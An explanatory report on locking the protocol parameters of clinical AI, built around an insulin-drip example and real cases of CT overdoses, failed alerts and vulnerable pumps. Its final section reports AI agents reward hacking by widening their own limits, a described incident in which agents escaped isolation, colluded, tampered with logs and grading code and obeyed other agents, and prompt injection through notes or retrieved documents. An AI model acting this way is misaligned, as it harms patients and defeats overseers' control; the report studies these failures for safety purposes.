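# Locking the treatment parameters of clinical AI so that only authorised people can change them

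## What are protocol parameters, and what does it mean to lock them?

Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data to advise on, or carry out, a step in care. For example, when a doctor prescribes a medicine, the software can check it against the patient's recorded allergies and show a warning if the two clash. Other systems work out a dose. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients Promotes Safety* (2025) describes an insulin calculator that one American health system built into its electronic health record. The calculator adjusts the rate of an insulin drip using the patient's current blood glucose, its rate of change since the last reading and any change in feeding. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that US law excludes some decision support from the definition of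 a medical device, but the FDA does review commercial insulin-dosing programs as devices.

A treatment protocol is a set of written rules that match patient findings to treatments. A nurse can follow it from a printed sheet, and a computer can run it as a program. A protocol parameter is a number in these rules that applies to every patient under the protocol, such as a target range, stop threshold or maximum dose. A locked parameter is one that the AI can read but only an authorised person can change.

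### The insulin example

Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, whether or not they had diabetes before, and intensive care units treat it with a continuous drip of insulin into a vein. Insulin lowers glucose. Too much of it causes hypoglycaemia, a level low enough to impair the brain and, at worst, to kill. Staff therefore measure glucose every 30 minutes to two hours while the drip runs, and each reading prompts a decision about the rate. In the example that runs from here to the end, an AI system proposes each new rate under a protocol with these parameters:

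- a target glucose of 140 to 180 mg/dL (7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L in the units that many countries outside the United States use);
- a stop threshold of 70 mg/dL, below which the drip must stop;
- a maximum rate of 8 units of insulin an hour.

The target matches current guidance. The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *Diabetes Care in the Hospital*, recommended 140 to 180 mg/dL for most intensive care patients with high glucose. Guideline Central's *Guideline Video* (2026) lists changes for the association's next edition, and the hospital changes it lists concern surgery. A March 2026 review, *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction*, still gives the same range as the recommended one for critically ill patients.

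The American Diabetes Association describes the trials behind that range. An early trial in a surgical intensive care unit found that aiming for 80 to 110 mg/dL cut deaths by 40% compared with a target of 180 to 215. Larger trials across several hospitals, including NICE-SUGAR, then compared 80 to 110 with 140 to 180 and found slightly more deaths in the group with the lower target (27.5% against 25%) and 10 to 15 times as much hypoglycaemia. Outside intensive care, there is less evidence and guidelines differ. The American association recommends 100 to 180 mg/dL on ordinary wards, while Austria's *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* applies the intensive care range of 140 to 180 to most ward patients on insulin.

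The stop threshold of 70 is more of a choice. The American association counts readings of 54 to 69 as level 1 hypoglycaemia and anything lower as level 2, so a drip that stops below 70 stops just as hypoglycaemia begins. Real protocols often stop the drip at a higher reading. *Efficacy and Safety of a Continuous Intravenous Insulin Protocol* (2025) tested a Japanese protocol that stops it below 80 in patients recovering from pancreatic surgery. The intensive care units in *Threshold of hyperglycaemia associated with mortality in critically ill patients* (2024) stopped it below 140 and gave glucose when readings fell below 70.

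The maximum rate of 8 units an hour is illustrative and doesn't come from any guideline. The pancreatic surgery protocol has instructions for drips running above 15 units an hour. Glytec's insulin-dosing program, Glucommander, warns of severe insulin resistance only above 500, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product.

### Using the protocol and changing it

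Suppose a patient's glucose is 230 mg/dL and the drip is running at 5 units an hour. The protocol needs a rule for how far to move the rate. In the pancreatic surgery protocol, a single step is 1 unit an hour when the drip is running at 3.1 to 6 units, and 1.5 units when it is running at 6.1 to 10. The AI therefore proposes 6. At the next reading glucose is still well above 180, so it proposes 7. At the reading after that, another step would take the rate to 8.5, which is over the maximum of 8, so the drip goes to 8 and stays there, and the software calls a doctor.

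The rate has risen by 60% in a few hours, but the AI has only used the protocol, without changing any of its parameters. Suppose the AI had instead raised the maximum from 8 to 12 units an hour in order to give 8.5. That would change the protocol, however small the increase in dose. For this patient, the immediate difference would be half a unit an hour, which may be harmless or even helpful. But the maximum would also go up for everyone else on the unit, including a patient with failing kidneys who needs less insulin than most. A run of falsely high glucose readings could then take that patient's rate to 12.

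The example has four layers that can change: the AI model, the protocol parameters, the patient settings and the individual dose. Developers can change the model through its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or its prompt (the standing written instructions that a language model receives). Weights and prompt count as one layer here because changing either alters how the model behaves in general.

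| What changes | In the insulin example | Who normally changes it | Whom the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights or prompt | Developers retrain the dosing model or reword its instructions | The vendor, or the hospital's own developers | Every patient, in ways that are hard to predict |
| A protocol parameter | The maximum rate goes from 8 to 12 units an hour | A person whom the hospital has authorised | Every patient under the protocol |
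| A patient setting | A doctor orders a target of 110 to 140 mg/dL after heart surgery | The treating clinician | One patient |
| The individual dose | The drip goes from 5 to 6 units an hour | The AI or the nurse, within the protocol | One patient, until the next reading |

Real products do not always separate these layers clearly. EndoTool IV 3.1, a rival to Glucommander from Monarch Medical Technologies, works towards a target range that a clinician can configure. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for EndoTool describes how the software also updates a set of "patient-specific terms" from earlier glucose readings and uses them to calculate the next dose, at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours. These terms are best seen as part of calculating the individual dose. They are not patient settings, because no clinician orders them, and they are not protocol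 parameters, because they apply to only one patient. The software can therefore still update them when the protocol parameters are locked.

The target range is difficult for a different reason, because it can be either a protocol parameter or a patient setting. The hospital's default of 140 to 180 is a protocol parameter, and the 110 to 140 that a doctor orders for one heart surgery patient is a patient setting. If the hospital also limits how far doctors may depart from the default, that limit is a protocol parameter too. If a hospital writes the maximum rate only in a language model's prompt, anyone who rewords the prompt can change that parameter, perhaps without noticing.

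### Two meanings of "locked"

In this report, a locked parameter is one that only authorised people can change. The FDA uses "locked" to mean repeatable instead. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm, by contrast, changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

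A little notation makes the difference plain. Write the calculation as *d* = *f*(*x*, *p*), where *x* is the patient's data, *p* is the set of protocol parameters and *d* is the rate that comes out. The algorithm is locked if *f* stays the same and always returns the same *d* for the same *x* and *p*. The parameters are locked if only an authorised person can alter *p*. When glucose is above target, the rule in the insulin example is

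*d* = min(current rate + step, maximum rate).

If the drip is at 7, the step is 1.5 and the maximum is 8, the function returns 8. If the maximum is 12, it returns 8.5. The function is the same in both cases and would pass any test of repeatability, but the patient gets a different dose because someone or something changed the maximum.

An algorithm can be locked while anyone can change its parameters. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a program that screens airport passengers for tuberculosis. Its design is locked, but the user can still change its performance by choosing its working point, the setting that trades missed cases against false alarms. The FDA describes Glucommander's algorithm as deterministic and rule-based, with parameters that the prescriber defines. A deterministic algorithm gives the same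 dose for the same parameters and readings, but who may edit those parameters depends on the program's access controls.

A product can also have a locked parameter and an unlocked algorithm. A language model that proposes drip rates may give 6.5 on one run and 7 on the next from identical data, because such models commonly choose their words partly at random. Its algorithm is therefore not locked in the FDA's sense. But if a limit check, a fixed program separate from the AI, compares every proposal with a maximum of 8 that the model cannot change, the maximum is locked. It would stay locked even if the developers retrained the model every night. Specialists also use the regulatory term somewhat loosely. RAPS applies "locked" to AI whose design does not change while it runs, but accepts that its results may still vary if it contains a random element. A hospital that finds the word in a product's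 documents still has to ask who can edit the maximum rate.

### How a parameter can change

A parameter can change through a direct edit, a learned update, an instruction hidden in input data, an altered unit or drug code, or a vendor update. Several of these can happen without bad intent or AI.

In a direct edit, someone with access types in a new value, which may be right or wrong. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites and found that build errors were among the most frequent causes. In a build error, the design is right but an analyst enters it wrongly, for instance by typing the wrong age limit into a rule. With insulin, an analyst might enter a maximum of 80 when the committee approved 8. Hospitals also tend to keep separate copies of their record system for development, testing and live care,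 and Wright and colleagues found that rules often broke when they were moved between copies. A value that was correct in the test copy can therefore be wrong in the copy used for patients. Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of earlier work on the problem.

The FDA describes a learned update in two stages. The algorithm learns from new data, and then the new version goes into use, after which the same input may give a different output. Suppose a dosing model retrains on the unit's own records, in which doctors have often approved rates above 8 for resistant patients. It may start to propose 10 routinely. If the ceiling existed only as a learned tendency in the model's weights, retraining has raised it without leaving an edit for anyone to find.

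Systems that read free text are at risk from hidden instructions. A language model receives its standing instructions and the patient's notes as one stream of text, and it can wrongly treat a sentence in the notes as an instruction. A scanned referral letter might contain the line "maximum insulin rate for this unit is now 12", which someone planted or copied from another hospital's protocol. If the model takes its limits from text, it may adopt 12 as the maximum. A rule-based calculator that accepts only numbers in set fields cannot take in such a sentence.

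Units and drug codes are harder to guard because a fault in them can leave the stored digits unchanged. Suppose a hospital stores the stop threshold as 3.9 mmol/L (equivalent to 70 mg/dL), and a software fault changes the unit label to mg/dL. A patient at a dangerously low 50 mg/dL is now far above the threshold of 3.9 mg/dL, so the stop does not trigger. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall AccuChek Connect Diabetes Management App* (2018) describes a similar fault, in which changing a phone's region setting could change the unit of measure in an app that advises on insulin doses. Roche Diabetes Care (2024), which makes the app, later reported three complaints about glucose meters that left the factory with the wrong configuration and displayed mmol/L instead of mg/dL.

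A rule can stop working, even if nobody edits it, when the drug code it refers to changes. Wright and colleagues describe an alert that suggested thyroid tests for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. Someone changed the drug's internal code in the hospital's medication dictionary but nobody updated the alert, so it stopped appearing for patients who started the drug after that. A maximum rate tied to the old code for a bag of insulin could stop applying in the same way.

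Finally, the vendor can change a parameter, or the code that applies it, in a new release. In May 2019 Monarch began recalling several versions of EndoTool IV because they calculated insulin doses that were too high. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Medical Technologies EndoTool IV* (2019) gives the cause as "software change control" but does not identify the value or code at fault. Vendor changes can also be planned and authorised. The FDA's clearance of Glucommander, dated 27 May 2026 in Innolitics' *Glucommander* (2026), included a plan that lets Glytec expand the intravenous target range after specified tests.

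### Why lock, and why not

One reason to lock parameters is that a wrong maximum applies to every patient and may look normal at each bedside, whereas a wrong dose harms one patient and the next reading may reveal it. Another is that the data available to an AI may not show the harm a setting causes. If a system had tuned its own glucose target, its data would have shown excellent control at 80 to 110 mg/dL. Only large randomised trials revealed the extra deaths, 2.5 in every hundred patients. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, guidance on the use of AI in healthcare that includes insulin drips among its examples, therefore asks hospitals to define the limits of the AI's authority in advance, including some that it must never exceed.

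However, a lock protects a parameter whether or not its value is right. A hospital that had locked in a target of 80 to 110 after the first trial would have kept it until someone got round to changing it, and a ceiling of 8 units of insulin will undertreat a patient who needs 15. It is also not obvious which value to lock. *Beyond blood glucose targets* (2026), a study of French intensive care units, notes that targets and insulin protocols differ between units, and that nurses reported departing from their local protocol 25% of the time. Locking the software's parameters would not prevent those departures.

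## What has happened when treatment settings changed without authorisation?

The best-documented case involves a CT scanner. These scanners use stored protocols, which are sets of numbers, such as tube current and voltage, that determine how much radiation a patient receives. The numbers are shared settings, like the maximum rate in the insulin protocol. They apply to everyone who has that type of scan, so an error in one of them repeats with every patient until somebody notices.

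### The Cedars-Sinai overexposures

CT brain perfusion scans show blood flow in the head and help doctors diagnose and treat stroke. In August 2009 a patient contacted Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles about patchy hair loss after a perfusion scan there. These scans don't normally cause hair loss, so the hospital stopped doing them and investigated. The hospital found that 206 patients had received about eight times the expected dose over 18 months, according to Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure*. The FDA's first alert, on 8 October 2009, put the dose to the head at 3 to 4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation), when the expected maximum was 0.5 Gy, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure*. Some patients had reddened skin as well as hair loss.

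The hospital attributed the error to "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting". The FDA investigated for a year and published its findings in *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010). Its inspectors concluded that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications, and found no evidence that the manufacturers had helped to modify any hospital's protocols. The FDA also described 0.5 Gy as the dose from the "unmodified" Cedars-Sinai protocol. The change therefore most likely happened inside the hospital, although the FDA did not say who made it or whether that person had permission. I think the evidence points to a deliberate edit whose effect nobody foresaw, not to tampering.

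The FDA's recommendations suggest one way such an edit can go wrong. Many scanners have automatic exposure control, which adjusts the radiation to suit the patient. If an operator switches it on without reviewing its pre-filled settings, they may not suit the scan, and the dose can be too high. The FDA gave this as a general warning and did not say it had happened at Cedars-Sinai.

Other hospitals had the same problem. By December 2009 the FDA had identified at least 50 more patients, according to Health Imaging's *FDA recommends more quality checks in response to excess CT radiation exposure*. By October 2010 the total was about 385 patients at six hospitals, which MedImaging places in California and Alabama. GE Healthcare and Toshiba made the scanners. The true number may be higher, because the FDA noted that a dose can exceed the expected level without causing visible injury. Some patients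 lost hair after an eightfold overdose, but a doubled dose would probably not have visibly injured anyone.

Staff could probably have caught the error much earlier by checking the dose index on the scanner's control panel. The FDA urged hospitals to compare this index with the usual dose for the protocol before each scan. It also recommended that any change to a default protocol go through the hospital's quality assurance programme, with a radiologist and a physicist approving both image quality and dose. Each hospital was to set its own alert level for perfusion scans, above which these specialists might need to review the scan. The FDA suggested a dose index of 1 Gy. The dose index is a different measurement from the skin dose of 3 to 4 Gy, but an eightfold overdose would very likely have exceeded the alert level. Because doctors may have good reasons to exceed it, the alert level was meant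 to work as a soft limit, which warns staff but lets them proceed, rather than a hard limit, which they cannot override. The FDA found no legal violations by the manufacturers but worked with them on clearer instructions and on software checks against unintended high doses.

### Who may edit a scan protocol

In 2012 the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), an American trade body, published XR 26, a standard for controlling access to CT scanners. The current edition is NEMA's *Access Controls for Computed Tomography* (2020). A scanner that meets the standard lets the hospital restrict certain functions, including saving protocols, to certain staff. A technologist without that permission can still scan patients but cannot overwrite the stored settings. Staff can also lock the console by hand. For quality assurance, the scanner records operator and patient information and details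 of any saved protocol changes.

The standard lets hospitals restrict editing, but each hospital decides who gets permission. Its stated scope does not include approval by a second person. NEMA does not intend it to change the access that service and applications staff already have, so a manufacturer's representative may still be able to alter a protocol.

Washington State's rules go further. Since July 2017, the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 246-226-040 Operating procedures* has required CT facilities to use measures such as password protection to prevent anyone from changing a protocol without approval from the lead technologist or lead physician. Facilities must document changes, and they may not let manufacturers' representatives make changes that affect dose or image quality without approval. Operators can still adjust the settings for a particular scan within approved limits,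 which matches the division between patient settings and protocol parameters in the insulin example.

There seem to be no published national figures on how many scanners meet XR 26. AuntMinnie's *Societies endorse rules on access to CT settings* lists support from several professional groups, including those of medical physicists and radiologic technologists. But the financial pressure in the United States was to meet a different standard, XR 29, which concerns dose control. ECRI's *Can Third-Party Software Make Your CT Scanner Compliant with NEMA XR-29?* (2014) explains that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay 5% less in 2016, and 15% less from 2017, for outpatient scans on scanners that failed XR 29. This penalty gave hospitals no financial reason to adopt XR 26.

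The Mayo Clinic used software to compare the scan protocols on two scanners with a master copy once a week for 24 weeks (Grimes, Leng and colleagues, 2016, *Implementation and evaluation of a protocol management system for automated review*). The comparison covered only abdomen and pelvis protocols, averaging 77 on one scanner and 87 on the other. The software flagged 309 modified protocols containing 712 changed parameters. Lead technologists judged 98 of those changes to be inadvertent, and about a quarter of the modified protocols contained at least one inadvertent change.

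Most of the 98 errors were not dangerous. Nearly half affected the text label on a series of images, and only two affected the tube current setting, which influences the radiation dose. Still, two accidental dose changes in under six months, on two scanners and for one region of the body, is not negligible. Grimes and colleagues did not find the cause of each error, but they describe two likely ones. A technologist can mistype a value, or adjust the settings for one patient and accidentally save them as the default. With insulin, the second mistake would be like a doctor setting a target of 110 to 140 for one heart surgery patient and accidentally making it the target for the whole unit.

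The first version of the software also could not detect errors that were already on the scanners, because it used whatever was there in week one as the master copy. Technologists found some of these errors a few weeks later, when a software upgrade prompted them to review the protocols by hand. The team then switched to a separately maintained master copy. AAPM, the American association of medical physicists, recommends in its practice guideline that hospitals document every protocol change and the reason for it, and keep old versions available for review.

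### Decision-support rules that failed

Decision-support software has a longer record of failures, though mostly in rules that remind doctors about tests rather than set doses. The fullest case histories are in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a 2016 paper by Adam Wright and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They had access to the source code, the logs and the developers, and investigated four malfunctions in the hospital's record system. They estimated the effect of each malfunction by modelling how many alerts the rule should have produced each day and comparing that with the actual number.

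The first was the thyroid-test reminder for patients on amiodarone. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the reminder still checked for 40. Nobody noticed until February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear while Wright was demonstrating the system. Existing patients kept the old code, and the reminder applied only after a year of treatment, so the change had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell as new patients replaced old ones, but too slowly to be easily noticed. The team estimated that the system failed to show 9,774 reminders, and fixed the rule the day after the demonstration.

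After this discovery, Wright and colleagues graphed all 201 active alerts and found that one, for lead tests in two-year-olds, had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should match. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never apply. The same mistake in a rule that stops an insulin drip when blood glucose falls below 70 mg/dL would let the drip continue. Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule. The hospital required staff to record every edit in a separate log, but the log contained no changes to this rule since 2006. There was also an automatic audit log, but a fault in it made the sequence of edits impossible to reconstruct, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what had changed. They estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost. Again,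 there was no record of who eventually corrected the rule.

The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. A software upgrade that developers considered low-risk caused about 859,000 extra reminders, including advice to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. The hospital fixed the problem within days. In the fourth case, a server restarted and its drug classification service stopped identifying any medicine as an antiplatelet drug (a drug, such as aspirin, that helps prevent clots). The record system then recommended antiplatelet treatment for heart patients who were already taking it. This fault caused nearly 70,000 extra alerts and took 19 days to resolve.

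These are counts of alerts, and one patient can trigger the same alert several times in a visit. The 2016 paper contains no estimate of how many people missed a test or came to harm.

The team surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software, through a professional mailing list to see whether other hospitals had similar trouble. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 11 saw four or more a year. Eighteen blamed an upgrade of the record system, 18 blamed changed codes or data fields, and 12 mentioned someone switching a rule on or off by mistake. Malfunctions had been discovered through user reports at 24 sites and through routine testing at nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The sample was small, and people who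 had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists outside Boston than of how common it is.

Wright and colleagues' later analysis of 68 malfunctions at 14 sites supports the same conclusion. Thirty-seven had been present since the rule went live, and the other 31 began later. Users reported 37 of the 68, while testing found only five. This is worrying for any rule that fails silently, because users notice a wrong alert far more readily than a missing one.

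Newer studies have found similar faults. *A Two-Phase Framework Leveraging User Feedback and Systemic Validation* (2025) covers a commercial system at 14 Canadian acute care sites over two years. The general malfunction rate was below 2%, and it rose when hospitals upgraded or installed record systems. This is compatible with the Boston survey, since a hospital with a low rate can still have several malfunctions a year. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reports eight malfunctions in a single blood pressure alert during its development and use, mostly from errors in design or construction. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more that involved the route by which a patient takes a drug. For instance, a rule might treat an ointment as though the drug reached the whole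 body.

A rule can also fail because hospital practice changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines a Mayo Clinic alert about isolation precautions for infected patients. Staff began to override it far more often in April 2023. The technical team found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. But the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, and the alert no longer fitted the way staff worked.

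### Infusion pumps

An outsider could also deliberately tamper with some infusion pumps. Many pumps hold a drug library, a file of the hospital's dose limits for each medicine, and receive updates to it over the hospital network. In May 2015 the FDA warned hospitals about Hospira's LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5 pumps, which deliver pain relief at the patient's request, and in July 2015 it issued a similar warning about the company's Symbiq pump. In both cases an unauthorised person could have reached the pump through a network and changed the dose. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's advisory on the LifeCare pumps, they could also accept a drug library without checking who sent it, so an outsider could have changed the dose limits too.

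The FDA knew of no patients harmed and no attacks in a hospital involving Hospira's LifeCare or Symbiq pumps. Hospira developed a new software version for the LifeCare pumps to fix the weaknesses. It had already stopped making Symbiq for other reasons, and the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps.

Ordinary upgrades have caused problems with pumps. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a health system where orders in the electronic record normally filled in the rate on the pump, until staff reported that this had stopped working. Colleagues at first dismissed the idea that recent upgrades were to blame, but pump data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. The upgrades were the cause, and the team tested a fix outside the live system before releasing it.

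### Which changes would a lock have stopped?

The table sorts the cases by cause and asks whether a lock would have been enough.

| Cause | Case | How long it lasted | Would a lock have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit with an unforeseen effect | Cedars-Sinai scans | About 18 months | Only if the editor had no permission to change protocols |
| An accidental save or typing error | Mayo Clinic scan protocols | Up to a week between checks, longer for older errors | Yes for staff without permission to save, no for those with it |
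| An edit to the wrong rule | Lead-test alert | 850 days | Only if permission covered one approved change at a time |
| A changed drug code | Thyroid-test reminder | Over three years | No |
| A failed outside service | Antiplatelet alert | 19 days | No |
| A software upgrade | Surplus reminders in Boston; pump rates that no longer filled in | Days to months | No, unless the lock also covered the software that uses the value |
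| Access by an outsider | Hospira pumps | No known attack | Yes, if the pump checked who had sent the change |

The pumps are the clearest case for a lock, but also the only case with no known incident. At Cedars-Sinai and in the lead-test case, whether a lock would have helped depends on what it checks. A lock that checks only whether someone is an authorised editor would not stop an analyst from editing the wrong rule by mistake, but one that requires approval for each specific change would. Even that might not have been enough at Cedars-Sinai, because someone could have approved the edit without realising how it affected the dose. The physicist's review and the alert level that the FDA recommended address that problem more directly.

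The 68 malfunctions give a rough idea of how common each cause is. Wright and colleagues attributed 25 to mistakes in designing or building a rule, and a lock would have kept those mistakes in place. In another 20, a new code, a changed set of values or a faulty outside service broke a rule that nobody had changed. Ten more came from defects in the record software, and three from alert text that didn't match the rule's logic. Seven arose when staff moved rules between copies of the record system, and a lock might have caught some of these if it compared the live copy with the approved one. In the last three, someone wrongly switched a rule on or off or edited a component without realising that other rules shared it. A lock is not an obvious remedy even for this group. One example is a flu vaccination reminder that stayed off because the person who should have enabled it was on leave.

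These proportions may not hold for insulin limits, because the 68 cases are alerts and the researchers could only count malfunctions that somebody had found. But they suggest that a hospital which locks its maximum rate of 8 units an hour also needs to keep checking that the limit works. Heeney, Malden and Sheikh (2022), in *Finding the ‘sweet spot’ between customisation and workflows when optimising ePrescribing systems*, interviewed someone who monitored local changes to alert settings across several hospitals and reversed those that departed from the provider's common safety rules. This kind of monitoring finds edits after someone has made them. To catch a changed drug code or a wrong unit, the hospital would also have to test what the software does with a patient's data.

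## Why might an AI system change its own limits?

Most of the failures described so far began with a person, a software upgrade or a changed drug code. An AI system can also change a limit itself. It might do so because a wider limit gives it a better score, because it learns from what clinicians do, or because it reads a sentence that looks like an order.

### When a wider range earns a better score

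An AI agent is a model that acts on its own towards a goal, for instance by running programs or editing files. Suppose a vendor builds an agent to manage insulin drips and scores it on time in range, here the share of glucose readings that fall within the target. For a target from *L* to *U*,

score = (readings from *L* to *U*) ÷ (all readings).

Suppose a patient's hourly readings are 230, 215, 204, 196, 190, 186, 178, 171, 165, 158, 150 and 146 mg/dL. Six of the twelve fall between 140 and 180, so the score is 50%. The agent could improve the score by dosing better, but that is slow and carries a risk of hypoglycaemia. If the scoring program reads the upper limit, *U*, from a file that the agent can edit, the agent could instead raise *U* to 200. The same readings would then score 75%, and with *U* at 250 they would score 100%. Raising *U* can never lower the score, because every reading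 that counted before still counts.

The patient may well do worse. A reading of 195 prompts a higher rate under the protocol but not with *U* at 200, so the patient's glucose stays high while the score improves.

An AI system that changes its own limits to score higher is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. This behaviour can develop without any plan to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely next time. If the model can edit its permitted dose range and doing so raises its score, training can reinforce the editing as well as good dosing. A calculator that only applies fixed rules and cannot write to its own files can't change its limits this way.

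The most detailed recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

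METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents believed that the scorer checked how they had found each answer, but according to OpenAI the version it used did not, so this work was useless.

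Some agents also interfered with the test itself. OpenAI says in its technical report that, from 9 July, one agent tried to replace a trusted software package with one it controlled, so that the system it had to break into would run the agent's own code. The agent succeeded in replacing the package in the shared store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test then used the replacement. On 19 July, other agents took control of a cluster of computers that ran test environments. Five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's investigation did not cover 19 July, so the evidence for that day comes only from OpenAI.

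Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found a growing number of attempts to find evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of the tools provided. The training process then reinforced this behaviour. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI gives the example of a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race.

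The July events are weak evidence of how often an AI agent controlling an insulin drip would edit its own target. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, it ran with reduced safeguards, and its assigned task was to break into software. A dosing agent should differ on all three counts. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that similar behaviour inside a hospital could have been much worse, but that is a journalist's judgement about a hypothetical case.

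An earlier episode, on 8 May, is closer to ordinary work. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, but failed, to get online by exploiting the company's internal software store. An agent that doses insulin can also face an impossible task. If a patient needs 15 units an hour and the maximum is 8, no dose the agent is allowed to give will reach the target. In the insulin example, the protocol has the software call a doctor when this happens. An agent that loses points for calling a doctor, or has no way to call one, can only accept a low score or find a way around the limit.

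### When the system learns from overrides and outcomes

A limit can also drift without an agent editing a file. Suppose the insulin unit treats its maximum of 8 units an hour as a soft limit. To reduce pointless warnings, the vendor lets the software raise the limit by 0.5 units an hour whenever doctors have overridden more than 80% of the last 50 warnings. If doctors keep overriding 90% of them, the limit reaches 12 after eight rounds, or 400 warnings, even though nobody on the unit has decided that 12 is safe.

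Each override may have been right for the particular patient, often one the doctor knew to be resistant to insulin, but the new limit applies to everyone, including the patient with failing kidneys.

Checking for harm before each increase would help less than it seems. Suppose one override in 200 leads to severe hypoglycaemia. A round of 50 warnings contains 45 overrides, so there is about an 80% chance (0.995⁴⁵) that none of them causes harm and the software raises the limit. Across all eight rounds, the expected number of patients harmed is about two. The drift is also hard to reverse. Once the limit stands at 9, a rate of 8.5 no longer produces a warning, so doctors have nothing to accept or reject and the software gets no feedback showing that the limit is too high.

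Learning from outcomes has a different weakness, because outcomes also depend on what nurses do. Suppose the unit's records include some drips that stopped late, when glucose had already fallen to 65 mg/dL. Few of those patients came to harm, because nurses saw the reading and gave glucose. Software that compares only stopping points with results could rate 65 as safe as 70, and perhaps better, since fewer patients rebound above 180. If the unit then relied on the software and checked glucose less often, nurses would catch fewer of these lows in time and more patients would come to harm.

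Both examples are hypothetical, and the evidence behind them is indirect. At the Mayo Clinic, a rise in overrides was a sign that the isolation alert no longer fitted the way staff worked. But somebody had to find out why overrides had risen to know whether the clinic should change the alert, retire it or retrain its staff.

OpenAI's training runs offer related evidence that learning can strengthen a behaviour before the people responsible understand it. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one run. An internal team had noticed some message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. The company measured the trend only afterwards, using monitoring tools it had improved with lessons from the incident. A hospital looking for a drifting insulin limit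 would have an easier job if the limit were a stored number that staff could compare with the approved one. If the limit existed only as a tendency in a model's weights, the hospital's position would be more like OpenAI's.

This kind of drift differs from the behaviour of devices designed to adjust a setting within a preset range, because people have at least reviewed and set that range in advance.

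### When the model reads a limit in a document

In the third route, which requires no score or learning, a language model mistakes a sentence in the patient's notes for an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when somebody plants the sentence on purpose.

The effect depends on what the model can do. A referral letter might give the unit's maximum rate as 12 when the stored maximum is 8. If the model can only propose rates, it may propose 10 for this patient, but the stored maximum stays at 8. If it also has a tool to edit the protocol, it may write 12 into the stored file and change the limit for every patient.

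Retrieval can change the limit a model applies without changing the stored limit. Many systems search a library of guidelines and add the relevant passages to the model's input. If another hospital's insulin protocol ends up in that library, the model may read the wrong maximum every time it looks up insulin. The error would affect every patient on an insulin drip, just as editing the protocol parameter would, but an audit of the parameter file would not find it.

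The July agents showed how readily a model can act on text from a source with no authority over it. They took instructions from one another through an improvised message board. One agent that was preparing to copy data from Hugging Face asked the others to hold. According to OpenAI, the others complied, and one reasoned that it should wait for a "GO" and ask permission. The agent that made the request had no right to give permission. In another case, an agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

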